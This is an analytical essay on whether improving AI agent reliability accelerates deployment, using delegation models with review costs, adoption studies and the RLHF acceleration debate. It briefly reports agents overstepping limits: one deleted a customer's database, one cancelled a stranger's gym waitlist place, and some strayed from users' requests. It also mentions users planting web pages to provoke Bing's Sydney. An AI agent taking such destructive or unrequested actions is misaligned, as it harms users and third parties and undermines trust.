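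Growth in use doesn't show whether agents have become more useful or more reliable. If the agent became ten times as useful, so that each task brought in $100 instead of $10, the retailer would give it 80 tasks even at a failure rate of 5 percent. The retailer would also give it 80 tasks if each one still brought in $10 but the agent failed a tenth as often.

### What changes when people check the work

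Companies can also use an agent and pay someone to check it, but the checking can cost more than the agent saves. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, analyzed 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents. In one post, which they paraphrase, a user supervised most of an agent's actions because it strayed so often from the request, and the work took "several times longer than just doing it myself".

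Suppose that a review costs $4 per task and catches nine out of ten failures. An unreviewed task is then worth *b* − *pL*, and a reviewed one is worth *b* − $4 − 0.1*pL*. If the retailer picks the better option for each task, or keeps the task for its employees when both would lose money, it divides its 100 tasks like this:

| Failure rate | Agent alone | Agent with review | Employees only |
|---|---|---|---|
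| 5% | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.05% | 80 | 20 | 0 |

When the failure rate falls from 5 to 0.5 percent, the number of tasks involving an agent rises by only a quarter, but the number that agents do alone rises from none to 50. The hospital uses the agent for 50 tasks throughout, but reviews all of them at the higher failure rate and none at the lower one. Better reliability can therefore greatly increase what agents do without supervision even if the number of users stays the same. To people worried about a race toward autonomy, that increase matters more than the number of users. The companies that limited their agents to short runs and human checks in 2025 could still reduce supervision in this way.

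Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, is a possible real case. It gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in February 2026, a month before Anthropic introduced auto mode, so the number of employees with access had little room to grow. Vorwerck reports that managing permissions had meant compiling lists of approved commands by hand, and that the platform engineering manager and most colleagues now use auto mode in every session. If the safer mode increased deployment at Garner, it did so by reducing the work of supervision. Anthropic published this account to promote auto mode, and the account includes no comparison with a similar company that kept the old prompts.

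### When other people bear the loss

The argument so far assumes that the company bears all the losses from its agent's failures. If others bear some of those losses, the company will give agents some tasks on which they do more harm than good. For example, an OpenClaw agent cancelled a stranger's place on a gym waiting list, and the agent's owner lost nothing.

Suppose that the hospital bears a tenth of any loss and its patients bear the rest. To keep the arithmetic short, leave out review again. The hospital now hands over a task when $10 exceeds a tenth of the expected loss, but the value to everyone still depends on the whole loss:

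| Failure rate | Tasks handed over | Net value to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 50 | about $500 |
| 0.005% | 100 | about −$1,500 |
| 0.0005% | 100 | about $750 |

Cutting the failure rate tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.005 percent, makes things worse overall because the hospital then hands over 50 dangerous tasks, each with an expected loss of $50 and a benefit of $10. The hospital gains because it bears only $5 of that loss. Another tenfold improvement makes those tasks worthwhile for everyone. This is the danger described in the acceleration argument, that an agent becomes safe enough to deploy before it is safe enough to do more good than harm.

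At the retailer, the same division of losses produces a different result. With a failure rate of 5 percent, the retailer hands over 80 tasks, and the total value to everyone is −$950. Reducing the rate to 0.5 percent leads the retailer to hand over the 20 most dangerous tasks too, which do more harm than good, but it also makes the 30 middle ones worthwhile, and the total rises to −$175. If companies have already deployed agents too widely, as the reply suggests, much of the benefit of better reliability comes from reducing the harm of that existing use, so faster deployment doesn't necessarily mean more harm.

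If companies had to compensate everyone their agents harmed, they would give agents only tasks with a positive total value. In this model, making agents more reliable could then never make things worse.

### People act on the failure rate they believe

Companies seldom know an agent's true failure rate, so they act on an estimate. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker using an AI system that succeeds 65 percent of the time. A worker who believes the rate is 70 percent may rely on the system too much. One who believes it is 60 percent does more of the work by hand and may miss out on useful help.

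People may be especially likely to underestimate the worst failures. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, who thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice. People who had experienced a given failure considered it easier to notice than those who had only judged it plausible. The survey collected opinions and didn't test what people notice, but the answers suggest that a user can go through a serious failure without taking it into account when judging the agent.

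Suppose the retailer again pays for all its losses, but believes its agent fails 0.5 percent of the time when the true rate is 5 percent. It hands over 80 tasks without review and loses an average of $40 each on 30 of them. If researchers then reduce the true rate to 0.5 percent, the retailer hands over the same 80 tasks and stops losing money on those 30. Repairing a fault that buyers haven't noticed can therefore prevent harm without speeding deployment, whereas repairing a well-known fault removes a reason for buyers to hold back.

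The reply faces a problem because it relies on agents' failures being public, and buyers who know about a failure are also more likely to notice when a developer fixes it. So the publicity that makes it so striking that they still use agents also makes better agents more likely to attract them.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 577 American adults that measured how much visible errors reduce use. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. Participants then stated the most they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them $0.50 if the tool succeeded. The price for each diagram was random, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Since the bid didn't affect the price, participants had no reason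 to bid less than using the tool was worth to them.

The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If participants had expected the success rates they saw and cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid about $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Going from one error to five therefore reduced the average bid by 6 cents instead of about 20. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, which may explain why they bid so little even after one error. They risked only a few cents, so a company that risks its customer database may respond much more strongly to errors.

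People also seem to respond less to better performance when they already use the AI a lot. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it decide. This effect was strongest for grammar tasks and weakest for questions about images, where people already delegated a lot. The reply depends on this combination of heavy use and a weak response to further improvement. But most companies in 2026 were far from using unsupervised agents that heavily.

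### The dispute over RLHF

People have already had this argument about RLHF, the technique that trains a model on human ratings of its answers. Nielsen credits Paul Christiano with developing it from the mid-2010s on. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough to please users, governments and the press. Christiano's 2023 essay on the technique's effects set off a long debate.

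Defenders of RLHF research argued that it had done little to speed up AI. They thought training a model on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and built for conversation, at a time when few people had noticed how good language models had become. In their view, people would have noticed soon anyway, probably by the release of OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, and other developers would have adopted RLHF once it mattered commercially. They also argued that doing the work early let safety researchers start sooner on harder problems.

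Critics replied that RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck. One credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, and pointed out that Anthropic was the only other company with its own RLHF system and that many of its staff had come from the same group of researchers. If others had been about to do the work anyway, we would expect some of them to have already started.

The critic's best evidence was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Users knew it as Sydney, and it became notorious for hostile replies. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained Sydney with the next best method after RLHF, and that the result wasn't commercially viable. If so, ChatGPT without RLHF might have failed too.

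But this belief about Microsoft's training was partly a guess. Another participant noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not, which points to poor training data. Sydney could also search the web, where users tried to plant pages that would provoke it. So it is uncertain how good a chatbot a careful company could have built without RLHF.

The two sides also estimated how much sooner the release of ChatGPT would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A defender put the effect at 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic put it at 8 to 16 weeks. Both figures cover all the effects of the release, and RLHF was only one cause of those effects. If RLHF accounted for half, it would bring AGI 4 to 8 weeks sooner by the critic's estimate.

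Both sides could accept that ChatGPT had added roughly $10 billion to a total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2 to 5 percent. The critic gave this money three to five times the usual weight because more of it would go directly toward AGI. The critic also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft. The gap between 4 and 8 weeks therefore comes mostly from hard-to-test judgments about what investors and rivals would do.

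Neither estimate measures deployment. RLHF could have brought chatbots many more users while bringing AGI only a few weeks closer, because adoption is only one influence on the pace of research. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* similarly argues that progress in agents will probably increase investment in AI, but that the success of agents probably depends more on technical factors than on investment. It is therefore more skeptical that such progress speeds up AI.

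### Judging the three versions of the reply

Reliability very probably affects deployment. Companies gave agents read-only access because mistakes would have been costly, and Nuro's engineers ran agents overnight in auto mode after the company had ruled out bypass mode. Participants in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues bid less after seeing more errors, even with only cents at stake. In the model, reliability has no effect only if almost every remaining task is like the hospital's dangerous ones and companies never stop reviewing work as agents improve.

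The claim that reliability matters less than capability, price and competition is harder to judge. In the simple model, a tenfold gain in usefulness and a tenfold drop in failures have the same effect, so their relative importance depends on which improves more and which improvement buyers notice. Buyers can probably see a new ability in an afternoon, but they need thousands of tasks to see that a rare disaster has become rarer. Capability may therefore have a larger effect on whether people try an agent.

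Other people's example may matter even more at that stage. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. They compared engineers in the same week and the same broad division, so that a company-wide push or an enthusiastic division would not distort the result. An engineer's odds of trying GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent, were 216 percent higher when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same manager's manager had recently used it than when none had. The odds were 82 percent higher when the engineer's own manager had used it. For continuing to use the agent, the corresponding increases in odds were smaller, at 66 and 22 percent.

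Close colleagues often do similar work, so they may adopt the same agent because it suits that work rather than because they influence each other. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also did not measure how reliable the engineers thought the agent was, so their results don't show whether reliability or social influence matters more. The two may reinforce each other. If better reliability persuades 100 engineers to adopt an agent, and every two new users bring in one more on average, the total is 100 + 50 + 25 + …, or 200 new users. Social influence would then double the effect of better reliability, just as it would double the effect of a lower price.

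The modest version of the reply is therefore plausible for people's first use of agents but less plausible for unsupervised work. A colleague's enthusiasm may persuade an engineer to try an agent, but whether the engineer can reasonably stop checking its work depends largely on how often it fails.

The last version is that companies would make agents reliable anyway. It is most convincing for faults that customers complain about. But a repair that would happen anyway can still happen sooner. Suppose a repair will lead 1,000 more companies to deploy an agent, and an outside researcher finds it six months before the developer would have. Deployment ends up at the same level either way, but the researcher has added 6,000 company-months of use and whatever the developer earns from it. If the developer was only two weeks behind, the researcher has added fewer than 500 company-months.

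The same lead time limits the good the researcher does, because the repair prevents accidents only until the developer would have made it anyway. Replaceability reduces both the harm and the benefit, and either could still be larger. Someone who dismisses the acceleration because others would have done the work can't also take full credit for the accidents the repair prevented.

How widely an improvement spreads can also depend on who makes it, even if someone else would have made it eventually. A developer that finds a better way to review an agent's actions may keep it for its own product, while an academic would probably publish it, so that every developer could use it at once. The published method would prevent more accidents, and more companies would also lose their reasons for waiting to deploy agents.

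### How to measure the effect

Researchers could estimate the effect of a publicized failure by comparing the change in the agent's use with the change in rival agents' use over the same period. Suppose an agent's weekly users rise from 100,000 to 110,000 in the two months after it deletes a customer's database, while those of an otherwise similar rival rise from 100,000 to 130,000. The agent then has an estimated 20,000 fewer weekly users than it would have had without the incident. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of lasting differences between the products and of anything that affects them equally, such as general enthusiasm for AI or a holiday.

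Comparing a product that had a publicized failure with one that didn't relies on the assumption that the two would have grown alike without the incident. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) makes a similar assumption when it estimates how the code editor Cursor affected open-source projects by comparing projects that adopted it with projects that did so later or never. Researchers can make the assumption more credible by checking that the groups followed similar trends beforehand, but they can't prove it.

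An incident can also affect the comparison product. If 5,000 of the rival's new users came from the affected agent because of the incident, both products would have reached 125,000 users without it. The affected agent then lost 15,000 users, but total use of agents fell by only 10,000, half the estimate. News of a failure may also scare people away from all agents, including the rival, and the comparison would then miss part of the effect. Claude Code is therefore a poor comparison for Cursor after the PocketOS deletion, since the agent that deleted the data also ran on a Claude model. An agent built on another company's model would be a better comparison.

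Employers' decisions can also look like users' preferences. Shortly after the period that Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied, Microsoft announced that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licenses and move those engineers to Copilot CLI. The researchers stopped their analysis before then because engineers forced to switch would have looked like people who chose the new tool. Any study of an incident would need to check whether employers had ordered a switch. Even a perfect study would measure how people respond to news of a failure, which may differ from how they respond to a real change in the failure rate.

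Studying changes in default settings also avoids the problem that people who choose a safer mode may differ from those who don't. LeadDev describes a study of Cursor by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago that used such a change. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, the study compared 24 organizations that had access to Cursor with 8 that did not. Code changes merged each week rose by 39 percent after Cursor made its agent the default. With only eight comparison organizations, unusual growth or decline at one or two could shift the result considerably. The study also measured the effect of having an agent rather than the effect of having a more reliable one.

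Auto mode's rollout provides a more direct test, because it became the default for Team customers in August 2026 while Enterprise customers still had to turn it on. If the new default caused people to give agents more work, the increase should appear first among Team customers, and among Enterprise customers only after their default changed. A new model released to everyone between the two changes would not produce that pattern. The March launch is less useful because Anthropic planned to extend the preview from Team to Enterprise customers within days.

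However, the price changed along with the default. A week before the August change, Anthropic stopped charging Team customers for the extra tokens that the automated check uses, and it planned to do the same for Enterprise customers when their default changed. The sums were probably small, since the check uses few tokens, but the price and default changes were too close together to separate their effects. Auto mode also both removes interruptions and blocks dangerous actions, so an increase in use could come from either.

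A randomized offer would separate these causes best. A developer could give an improved agent first to randomly chosen customers, keeping the price and the number of prompts the same for everyone. The groups would then not differ systematically in skill, enthusiasm, type of work or traits nobody had thought to measure. The developer could also tell half of each group their agent's measured failure rate. Comparing the four resulting groups would show how much people respond to better performance and how much to learning about it.

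Not everyone accepts an offer, so the developer should compare everyone who received it with everyone who didn't. Suppose 60 percent of the first group use the improved agent, compared with 10 percent of the second, and customers hand over an average of 105 tasks in the first group and 100 in the second. The extra five tasks per customer come from the 50 percent who use the agent because of the offer, so each of them hands over an average of ten more tasks. This calculation assumes that the offer has no effect on people who ignore it.

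Colleagues could break that assumption by copying each other, as Microsoft's engineers may have done. Assigning whole companies at random would keep most of this influence within one group, but it would require many more participants. Precise results were hard to get in randomized trials of earlier coding assistants, even with many developers, because output varies widely between developers and not everyone offered a tool uses it.

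The choice of outcome also matters. Demirer and colleagues found that large gains in coding activity shrank sharply by the time software reached users, so counting code changes could overstate the effect. The most useful outcomes for the acceleration argument would be the share of work that agents do without review and whether they can change production systems. An experiment on existing customers would also miss companies that have no agent yet. To include them, a developer would have to randomize its offers to prospective customers and wait to see which of them bought.
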